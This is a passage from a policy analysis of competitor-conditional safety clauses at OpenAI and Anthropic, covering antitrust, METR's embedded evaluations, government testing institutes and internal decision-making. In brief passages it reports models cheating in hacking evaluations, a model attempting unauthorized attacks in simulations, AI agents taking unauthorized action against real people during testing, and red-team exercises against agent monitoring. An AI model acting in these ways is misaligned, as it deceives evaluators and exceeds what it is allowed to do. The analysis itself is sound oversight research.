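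On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic took little legal risk when they tested released models and published the results. They would take much more if they agreed not to release a model before March, since that would limit what customers could buy. Agreeing on how strict their filters should be would also be risky, because strictness is part of a product's quality, and companies compete on quality. A good motive might not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, also from 1978, the Supreme Court rejected the defense that a ban on competitive bidding kept engineers from doing unsafe work.

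These limits affect Anthropic's restraining clauses more than OpenAI's relaxing clause, because OpenAI mainly needs facts about a system that already exists, while Anthropic's lead depends partly on competitors' future plans. Anthropic can publish and follow its policy without agreeing to anything with its rivals. But if rivals privately sent Anthropic their development schedules, knowing that it might then delay, a plaintiff could argue that the companies had an understanding.

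Even public statements can lead to a lawsuit. The Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The suit concerns the pace of development rather than the exchange of test results, and it is only an allegation. Still, it shows that customers, as well as the government, can make cooperation expensive.

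Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Each may be right about a different kind of cooperation. The companies tested each other's models in 2025 without a waiver, but a joint decision about when to train or release models is much closer to what the law forbids. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

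Older US guidance for health care shows what a cautious exchange might look like. Until 2023, the antitrust agencies generally did not challenge surveys of prices and wages if a third party ran them, the data were more than three months old, and at least five providers contributed to each figure. No provider could account for more than a quarter of a figure, and the data had to be combined so that nobody could identify one provider's data. A finding about one named AI company's safeguards could not meet those conditions. Using a third party may not remove the antitrust risk either, since courts can find an agreement between competitors who coordinate through a common partner.

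### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the best-documented example of a private evaluator with deep access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. METR reviewed data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI inside the company. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to use the models. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions.

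Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, the evaluator, could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

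Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers move faster. They were therefore meant to keep that information from competitors, including any trying to judge Anthropic's progress. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". When a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, responded in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White refused to provide the unredacted text but accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

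With access to the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report, METR could still catch a difference that outsiders could not. The private version expressed less certainty than the public one about how far AI had sped up the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

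METR has worked under several sets of terms. In a pilot in February and March 2026, it studied the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, none of the four could block publication, but each could leave silently before approving the use of its private information. Under an older arrangement, Anthropic could veto an entire review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had redacted nothing.

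| METR's work | What METR saw | What the company could withhold | What METR told readers about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot at four companies, February to March 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning; information on use and monitoring | Any private information about itself | Only redactions METR considered highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Any part of the review, or all of it | That Anthropic had redacted nothing |
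| Assessment of Anthropic's research, August to October 2026 | Internal data, scores of unreleased models and interviews | Any private information | Whether there were redactions and which findings depended on them |

An evaluator can also check whether redactions are justified. METR (2026) reviewed five redactions in an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and concluded that publishing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk. It disagreed slightly with how Anthropic had labeled two of the passages, one of which Anthropic had marked as intellectual property and METR considered only commercially sensitive. A competitor could at least learn from such a review whether a company was using redactions to hide bad results.

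### One evaluator inside two companies

METR has already seen much of the evidence needed to compare OpenAI and Anthropic. During the pilot, it had access to both companies' best internal models in the same month. METR's *Updates* also lists two three-week exercises in 2026 in which testers attacked a company's system for monitoring its own AI agents, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October. METR found new weaknesses in both systems, but the separate exercises do not show which company's monitoring was stronger.

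In the pilot, METR made "efforts not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". It could in principle agree with both companies to answer one narrow question, such as whether a rival's model had passed a given score, and to reveal nothing else. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, but repeated questions could reveal the score itself. If the score is a whole number from 0 to 99, seven well-chosen questions are enough to find it exactly, because seven answers can distinguish 2^7, or 128, possibilities. The companies would therefore have to fix the question in advance and limit how often anyone could ask it.

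Cryptography offers a way for two companies to compare confidential figures without an intermediary. In 1982 Andrew Yao described how two millionaires could learn which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes. But the method cannot stop either party from entering a false figure. An evaluator with access to a company's systems can check its figures, and when the subject is a rival's safeguards, checking the figures is harder than comparing them.

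Secrecy makes it harder to compare two companies' safeguards fairly. The fairest test uses the same testers for both, but at the strictest of METR's six levels of secrecy, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model (METR, 2026). Separate teams could each apply the same scoring rules and give only their scores to a third person, though the comparison would then depend on whether the teams were equally skilled.

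Both companies would also have to consent, and their incentives would depend on the clause. A developer with weak safeguards gains little from letting an evaluator confirm this for OpenAI. A developer far behind Anthropic might gain from letting an evaluator confirm the gap, since Anthropic would then have to delay, but the developer might not want its investors to find out. If a company could withdraw after seeing its result, as in the pilot, the published comparisons would mostly be flattering.

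METR says it accepts no money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers, but uses large amounts of free model access from the companies. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it needs the companies' cooperation but not their money. METR admitted that its wish to keep good relations affected the pilot, including how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main question. In a comparison for section 4.3, the main finding would be an unflattering claim about a named company.

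An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is also an attractive target for attackers. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to METR's account for public models, and in May they tried to reach internal data through a part of its system that METR had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes they got no sensitive information but called both incidents near-misses.

### Amodei's proposal and its critics

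In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees, and urged other developers to do the same. The evaluators would check whether a company followed its safety commitments and would report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

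Anthropic had begun in October with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require certain sensitive findings to be redacted. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess and do not depend on it financially.

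Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works alongside some of them in a shared research center. Gyges argues that financial auditors with such ties would have to step aside. He adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can end its access at any time.

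The last objection is the most serious for a voluntary arrangement, because a developer could dismiss its evaluators after a bad report. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, and legislation could give embedded evaluators the same protection, so Amodei's November proposal partly answers Gyges. Legislation would not make METR any larger, however. If each of the Forum's six members needed as many people as the study of Anthropic's research, METR would need about 15 full-time staff for eleven weeks to answer one question about all six. That is more than half of the 25 technical staff it lists. A US law would also do little to put evaluators inside Chinese developers, and Anthropic must consider those developers before concluding that it leads every competitor.

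Cotra, whose employer would do much of this work, objects instead that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify. She argues that evaluators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. OpenAI's clause is also vague. An evaluator with complete access to two companies would still have to decide what "comparable safeguards" means before it could say whether a rival had them. Published evidence would also let competitors learn from each other without private exchanges, but a developer can use much of it to speed up its own research.

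## Government testing institutes as neutral judges

Private evaluators work at the invitation of the companies they assess, and a rival with weak safeguards has little reason to invite them. A government testing institute has no product to sell and could have legal power to demand access. Three public bodies now test leading AI models: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Union's AI Office. None of them rules on one company's safeguards at another's request, but some of their work would help establish parts of a trigger.

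### The three institutes in late 2026

AISI, founded in 2023, has published the most of the government testing institutes, but it can't compel developers to cooperate. It tests closed models under voluntary arrangements with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Developers don't have to show AISI a model before releasing it, or act when its assessment differs from their own, and the government lacks powers to halt a deployment. In October the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere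 in the world.

CAISI belongs to NIST, the standards agency within the US Department of Commerce. The government recently renamed it CAISSI, but it published its evaluations under the old name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating both American and "adversary" systems. In May 2026 the center agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no AI company or other federal agency is legally required to listen to it.

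CAISI is also small and unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, has no permanent leader and now reports informally to a White House office. In June the administration ordered it to stop publishing its evaluations. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote about the order to two officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, whom Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* names as one of the people who gave it. CAISI still published assessments of two Chinese models in July, but ABC News reports that it had stopped publishing by November.

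The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, Article 92 of the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, either to check compliance when a company's documents are not enough or to investigate a large-scale risk. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts. It can then require the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by alerting the office to a risk. A competitor cannot demand an evaluation and might never learn the result, because the Act protects trade secrets.

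### The evaluation of DeepSeek

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study leading Chinese models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, some of them private.

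The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in hacking and software engineering, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

The difference in safeguards was much larger. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8 percent. Even if CAISI had tried only 30 requests on each side, the 95 percent confidence interval for that 86-point gap would be about 73 to 99 points. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker uses malicious instructions to divert a model from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on leading American models. Hijacking mainly endangers DeepSeek's users, so this result is less relevant to section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework, which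 might let OpenAI relax its safeguards.

CAISI therefore clearly answered one question in OpenAI's trigger. DeepSeek's safeguards were much weaker, at least in the sense of being easier to get past. But the trigger also requires High or Critical capability, and DeepSeek's models appear to have fallen short of it, judging by their hacking scores. In a CAISI table published that December, V3.1 scored 36.7 and 40.0 percent on two hacking benchmarks, while gpt-oss scored 42.2 and 49.5. OpenAI had judged gpt-oss to be below High in cybersecurity even after training it to attack. Nobody gave V3.1 the same training for these tests, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but section 4.3 probably did not cover the model despite its weaker safeguards.

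### Later evaluations

The December table came from CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI tested the model's capabilities and political censorship but reported nothing about its safeguards against misuse.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 again included no safeguard results. CAISI (2026) combined benchmark scores by a method similar to Epoch AI's, on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by 10. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

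DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked those on which V4 Pro did badly. A company judging a competitor could easily pick benchmarks that way, even without meaning to.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the assessment that best fits section 4.3. It covers a model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released with downloadable weights in June 2026. CAISI tested closed American models with their filters off to measure capabilities, and with the filters on, as the public would use them, to measure safeguards.

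GLM-5.2 was about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent, compared with 57.2 for Claude Mythos Preview and 40.7 for GPT-5.5. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks that stated no malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, though fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI graded those answers for detail but not accuracy, so the results show how readily GLM-5.2 responds but not how much it would help someone make a weapon.

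Some of these samples were small. CAISI used 30 openly malicious hacking requests, so a model that refused all of them might still answer almost 10 percent of such requests. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks, which shows that it usually helps, though its true refusal rate could be as high as 26 percent.

Later in July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model outscored GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, 32 percent to 24. It never gained full control of its target in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of 10 attempts, compared with six and seven for the strongest closed models, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so even a perfect record would not prove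 Critical capability, which involves attacks on well-defended systems.

| Models tested | Institute and date | Capability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | NIST, September 2025 | Behind the best American models | Much easier to jailbreak and hijack |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI, December 2025 | Behind GPT-5 in hacking | No result |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, May 2026 | About eight months behind overall | No result |
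| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking | No refusals on exploit tasks; more biology answers than American models |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Above GLM-5.2 and below the best American models in hacking | Did not prevent attempted attacks |

All these models were already public, so there was no doubt that the developer had released them. None of the evaluations measured help with biological weapons, the ability to automate AI research or the security of a company's weights. The evaluations are therefore almost no help in applying Anthropic's two commitments to delay, which depend on automated research.

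The institutes also did not test whether any model was past one of OpenAI's thresholds, but their results can suggest an answer when they include a model that OpenAI has already classified. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 helped to develop attacks without refusing, so the two July reports together come closer than any of the others to showing that OpenAI's trigger has been met.

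The institutes' tests don't quite "rigorously confirm" that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is comparable. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, without definite proof that it had reached the threshold. GLM-5.2 did worse on longer simulated attacks, where it got only as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI has also never said whether Z.ai counts as a frontier developer.

There is much less public evidence for a dispute between two American companies. AISI has published hacking evaluations that name Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and in September it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It discloses less when it compares safeguards. Its Frontier AI Trends Report does not name the two systems whose resistance to jailbreaks differed so widely, and techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends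 Report* describes the report's results as aggregated to show general trends. AISI may well be able to rank the companies' safeguards, but it hasn't published a ranking.

### How neutral the institutes would be

A fair comparison needs equal access to both companies' systems. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI had access to American models with their filters off, and it downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on its own servers. A closed rival could refuse CAISI or AISI either kind of access. It could reasonably cite security, because in 2026 AI agents that AISI was testing took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a ministerial statement to Parliament, lists this incident beside those at OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI has since tightened its security, but a developer might still hesitate to hand over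 its most dangerous model without filters.

CAISI tested the American products with all their outer filters, but it ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights, without any filters their developers might add online. It acknowledged that tests of the developers' own services could give different results. The DeepSeek evaluation, too, is therefore open to the objection that it compared complete products with a component. This objection is fairly weak for misuse, because an attacker can download the same weights and skip the filters. It would be much stronger if CAISI tested a closed rival without its filters, because attackers would have to get past them.

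CAISI tried to put equal effort into each model. In 2026 it used the same agent software and the same limits on how much text the models could process. It ran Chinese models at their developers' recommended settings and reproduced some of the developers' own scores to check that it had set the models up correctly. For mathematics it used a special prompt from Z.ai, without which scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. AISI put less work into getting the best performance from open models and concluded that it had probably underestimated them slightly. Underestimating a rival is a safe error when OpenAI wants to relax its safeguards, because it makes the rival look less capable. Overestimates are also possible, because AISI found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations and any cheating it missed would raise a model's score.

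The institutes can work quickly. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared a week after the model's release, while CAISI's assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking took about five weeks. The faster result was less certain because CAISI based its estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on a single benchmark. Five weeks would be too slow for many disputes over safeguards. For example, Anthropic replaced the filter on Claude Fable 5 about three weeks after launch.

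No institute can reach every competitor. The Commons committee points out that most of the leading models are developed by companies in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. The EU's powers cover foreign companies that offer a model on the European market. But the AI Act excludes research and development before a model goes on the market, so a company could argue that the AI Office can't test a model the company uses only in-house. Anthropic's commitments to delay may depend on such a model, perhaps one in a Chinese laboratory that sells nothing in Europe.

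CAISI would have the most trouble showing independence from trade and security policy. When it published its DeepSeek evaluation, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation also covered DeepSeek's prices and its repetition of Chinese government narratives, which matter for commercial and political rivalry but not for OpenAI's trigger. CAISI's current duties include helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on a trade restriction list. A Chinese developer could reasonably fear that evidence it gave CAISI would reach the officials deciding whether to punish it.

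The results look less political than Lutnick's statement. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open models. AISI, which works for another government, found that GLM-5.2 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 at short hacking tasks. The two institutes are not fully independent, since they share research and CAISI ran its tests with AISI's open-source software. Even so, CAISI probably did not invent DeepSeek's weaknesses. The bias is more likely to come from what it investigates and what it is allowed to publish. In the assessments that name models, CAISI evaluates Chinese models and uses American ones for comparison.

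The US government's dispute with Anthropic shows why a US testing institute might not be a neutral judge between two American companies. The Pentagon effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, which Transformer attributes partly to hostility toward Anthropic. In June the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, but its results had little influence on the decision.

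Nothing suggests that CAISI's technical staff skewed a test to hurt Anthropic, but their superiors could ignore a finding, delay it or forbid them to publish it. If CAISI told OpenAI that Anthropic lacked comparable safeguards, outsiders could not tell whether that judgment was technical or motivated by the dispute.

AISI is further removed from that dispute but faces its own pressures. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as "treading a delicate path" between keeping Britain in touch with the American and Chinese developers and answering louder calls for regulation. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. Developers give it access voluntarily, so an American company that disliked its findings could withhold its next model. The AI Office doesn't depend on goodwill for access, but it is part of the Commission, which also negotiates the EU's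 trade agreements.

### A possible procedure

The United States already has something close to a confidential yes-or-no finding. A June 2026 executive order set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", and the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to such models before selected partners get them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centers that take no money from the developers they would assess. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration had not published the testing framework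 it finalized in August.

A procedure for competitor-conditional clauses would need to cover both safeguards and capability, with rules that both companies could read. It would apply if, for example, OpenAI believed a rival had released a model with High capability in cybersecurity but without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI would first send the institute a request naming the product, the version and the evidence. It would also have to define "High" and "comparable" in measurable terms, which would be useful even if the request went no further, because OpenAI's framework doesn't define "comparable". The institute would reject requests based on little more than a news story, since otherwise a large company could keep a small one permanently busy defending itself.

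The institute would then write a test protocol and let both companies comment on it before testing began. The protocol would fix the benchmarks, the time and computing power given to each model, the number of harmful requests, and the results that would count as a yes. OpenAI's own system would go through the same tests, with filters off for the capability tests and on for the safeguard tests. If the rival would not provide a version without filters, the institute could test the public one and count every refusal as a failure. This would give a lower bound on the rival's capability, so its lack of cooperation could not by itself help OpenAI get a yes.

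Next, the rival would see the test results and records and have perhaps two weeks to answer. It might show that the institute had used the wrong settings, or reveal in confidence how it vets customers and monitors their accounts. It might also fix the weakness. The institute would then retest the system, and if the fix worked, OpenAI would have no case for relaxing its own safeguards.

Finally, the institute would tell both companies "yes", "no" or "not established", for one version of each product on one date. A "yes" should be kept confidential because criminals could use it to identify the powerful model that was easiest to misuse. But this would be hard, because Section 4.3 requires OpenAI to acknowledge publicly that it has adjusted its safeguards, and if only two or three rivals had suitable models, attackers could try each of them.

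The process would last eight weeks if the institute took one week to accept the request, one to settle the protocol, three to test, two to hear from the rival and one to decide. The rival's filters might change more than once in that time, so the institute would have to repeat a short version of the safeguard tests on the final day. Even if the institute answered yes, it would have settled only the facts about the rival, and OpenAI would still have to meet the other conditions in section 4.3.

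### The WTO's rule against judging one's own case

Governments faced a similar problem in trade. A country that wants to retaliate with tariffs has an incentive to find that another country has broken a trade agreement. Article 23 of the World Trade Organization's Dispute Settlement Understanding therefore bars members from deciding alone that a violation has occurred. They must use the organization's dispute procedure, and any conclusion they reach must agree with the ruling.

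Article 23 also prevents the winner from choosing its own remedy. If the losing country does not comply within a reasonable time, the winner needs authorization to retaliate, and Article 22 requires the retaliation to be equivalent to the harm. Arbitrators can decide the amount if the two sides disagree. Under section 4.3, by contrast, OpenAI would decide whether its rival lacked comparable safeguards, how far to lower its own safeguards and whether the change met the conditions.

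Section 304 of the US Trade Act of 1974 required the country's trade representative to determine whether other countries had violated US trade rights, in some cases before the WTO had finished its proceedings. In a report that the WTO adopted in 2000, a dispute panel considered that reserving the right to decide early seriously threatened Article 23, even if the United States never used that right. The United States avoided losing only because it had formally undertaken to wait for the WTO's rulings. By analogy, OpenAI could keep section 4.3 but promise not to use it until an outside body had confirmed the facts.

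The analogy is limited because WTO members agreed to common rules and a common judge, while an AI company's rival may have promised nothing and may not accept the institute's authority. Tariffs also fall mainly on businesses and consumers in the two countries, but weaker safeguards could harm people anywhere, which is a reason to be stricter about AI companies judging alone. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which now has no members and has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A country that loses a case can therefore prevent the ruling from taking effect by appealing it. A procedure for AI companies would be just as fragile if one government could leave the institute without a director or stop it from publishing.

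### Why an institute might decline

An institute set up to reduce AI risks may not want to issue findings that are mainly used to justify weaker safeguards. If it found that a competitor's system was comparable to OpenAI's and lacked comparable safeguards, and OpenAI then relaxed its filters, many people would take the finding as official approval. If someone then used OpenAI's model in a serious attack, the institute would share the blame for OpenAI's decision.

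The role could also damage the institute's other work, because companies would be less willing to let AISI look for weaknesses in their safeguards if a competitor could use the results against them. Exchanges between Frontier Model Forum members carry a similar risk.

An institute that found a dangerous and poorly protected model would also have better options than informing a competitor. It could warn its government or press the developer to fix the model. The AI Office could go further and require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the European market. If that worked, OpenAI's trigger would no longer hold. The AI Office therefore has the least reason of any institute to certify the facts for OpenAI, even though it has the most power to establish them.

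Refusing also has a drawback, because OpenAI would then judge its rival alone and on worse evidence. To avoid this, an institute could agree to tell OpenAI only when the trigger was clearly not met, so that it could block a relaxation of safeguards but never endorse one. However, OpenAI might take silence to mean that the trigger was met, unless the institute also stayed silent whenever it had not investigated.

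An institute could more easily support the clauses that restrain Anthropic. If AISI confirmed that a competitor had a much better protection that Anthropic could afford to copy, Anthropic would have to try to catch up. A mistaken finding would waste some of Anthropic's time and money but would not weaken anyone's safeguards.

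## Who makes the finding inside the company, and how self-interest bends it

OpenAI and Anthropic each decide for themselves whether a trigger has been met, and neither needs an outside body's agreement. The decision can cost or save the company a great deal of money.

### Who decides at OpenAI

In section 4.3 of its framework, OpenAI writes only that "we" must confirm the facts about the rival and assess the overall risk. The general procedure in Appendix B presumably applies. Under that procedure, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 still referred readers to this appendix.

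The advisory group depends on the OpenAI leaders it advises. They appoint its members for one-year terms, choose its chair, and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The group must also try to keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". A member who insisted that a rival's safeguards were comparable to OpenAI's would deny colleagues a launch with fewer safeguards, and would need the leaders to reappoint them after a year.

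The chief executive is responsible for the company's revenue and gains the most from a finding that allows weaker safeguards. Strict filters annoy customers, and monitoring is expensive. OpenAI estimated in August that its new internal monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

The board's safety committee is further from the launch, but OpenAI does not need its approval before lowering safeguards. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign site, notes that nine of the 11 directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, also sit on the board of the for-profit business. One of the other two, Zico Kolter, chaired the safety committee when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, so at least the committee's chair was not also a director of the business. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, sees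 early signs that the nonprofit is not overseeing safety closely enough.

It is less clear who would gather the evidence about a rival. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists.

### Who decides at Anthropic

At Anthropic, specialists draft each Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or release. Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, as the officer in October 2024. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report and the internal criticism after the decision, but they must approve any report in which marginal risk is a major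 factor.

OpenAI has no equivalent of that approval rule. The Trust can elect a majority of Anthropic's board. Anthropic designed it so that its members would have no financial stake in the company, and they therefore gain little from a finding that suits the company.

But Anthropic does not specify who determines whether marginal risk played a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about interpreting the policy, and so may get to decide whether a decision he or she helps make needs anyone else's approval.

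The approval rule also doesn't cover the commitments in Appendix A. If the chief executive and the officer concluded that a rival was close behind, the commitment to delay would not apply. They would not need the board or the Trust to agree unless they also relied heavily on the rival's system in a marginal risk argument.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) calls Anthropic's rules "substantive safeguards" but asks how the company would settle a disagreement among management, the board and the Trust. Outside shareholders could rarely force a resolution. To enforce the trust agreement in court, they would need to hold at least 10 percent of a certain class of votes for a year and keep that share throughout the lawsuit.

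### Which answer is convenient

| Clause | Finding that spares the company cost | Approval needed outside management |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, section 4.3 | The rival's model is dangerous and poorly protected | None |
| OpenAI, section 4.2 | Other companies' models have already raised the baseline risk | None |
| Anthropic, in the lead | At least one rival is close behind | None |
| Anthropic, competitors have strong measures | At least one rival cannot show that its risk is contained | None |
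| Anthropic, general upleveling | The rival's protection is not much better, or would cost more to copy | None |
| Anthropic, section 3.3 | Rivals pose similar risks, so Anthropic adds little | Board and Trust, if the argument plays a major role |

A relaxing clause rewards OpenAI for finding that its rival is dangerous and careless, while restraining clauses reward Anthropic for finding that competitors are close behind or that their safety is unproven. In practice, both companies benefit from believing that their rivals are capable and poorly protected, and each could easily believe this of the other.

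A biased finding is easier to notice under OpenAI's clause, because the company must announce that it has adjusted its safeguards. If Anthropic wrongly concluded that it had no lead, it would carry on as before, and outsiders might never learn that it had considered the question.

Small biases can compound when a trigger depends on several judgments. Suppose OpenAI must decide whether the rival's model is High, whether its safeguards are weaker, whether the overall risk would stay about the same, and whether OpenAI would remain more protective. If an impartial reviewer had an independent 50 percent chance of answering yes to each question, all four answers would be yes about 6 percent of the time (0.5^4). For a biased reviewer with a 60 percent chance on each, it would be about 13 percent, roughly twice as often.

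The same arithmetic makes restraint less likely for Anthropic. Suppose it has five competitors, and an impartial reviewer would have a 90 percent chance of finding clear evidence that each one was far behind. The reviewer would have a 59 percent chance of finding that evidence for all five. If bias reduced the chance for each competitor to 80 percent, the chance for all five would fall to 33 percent.

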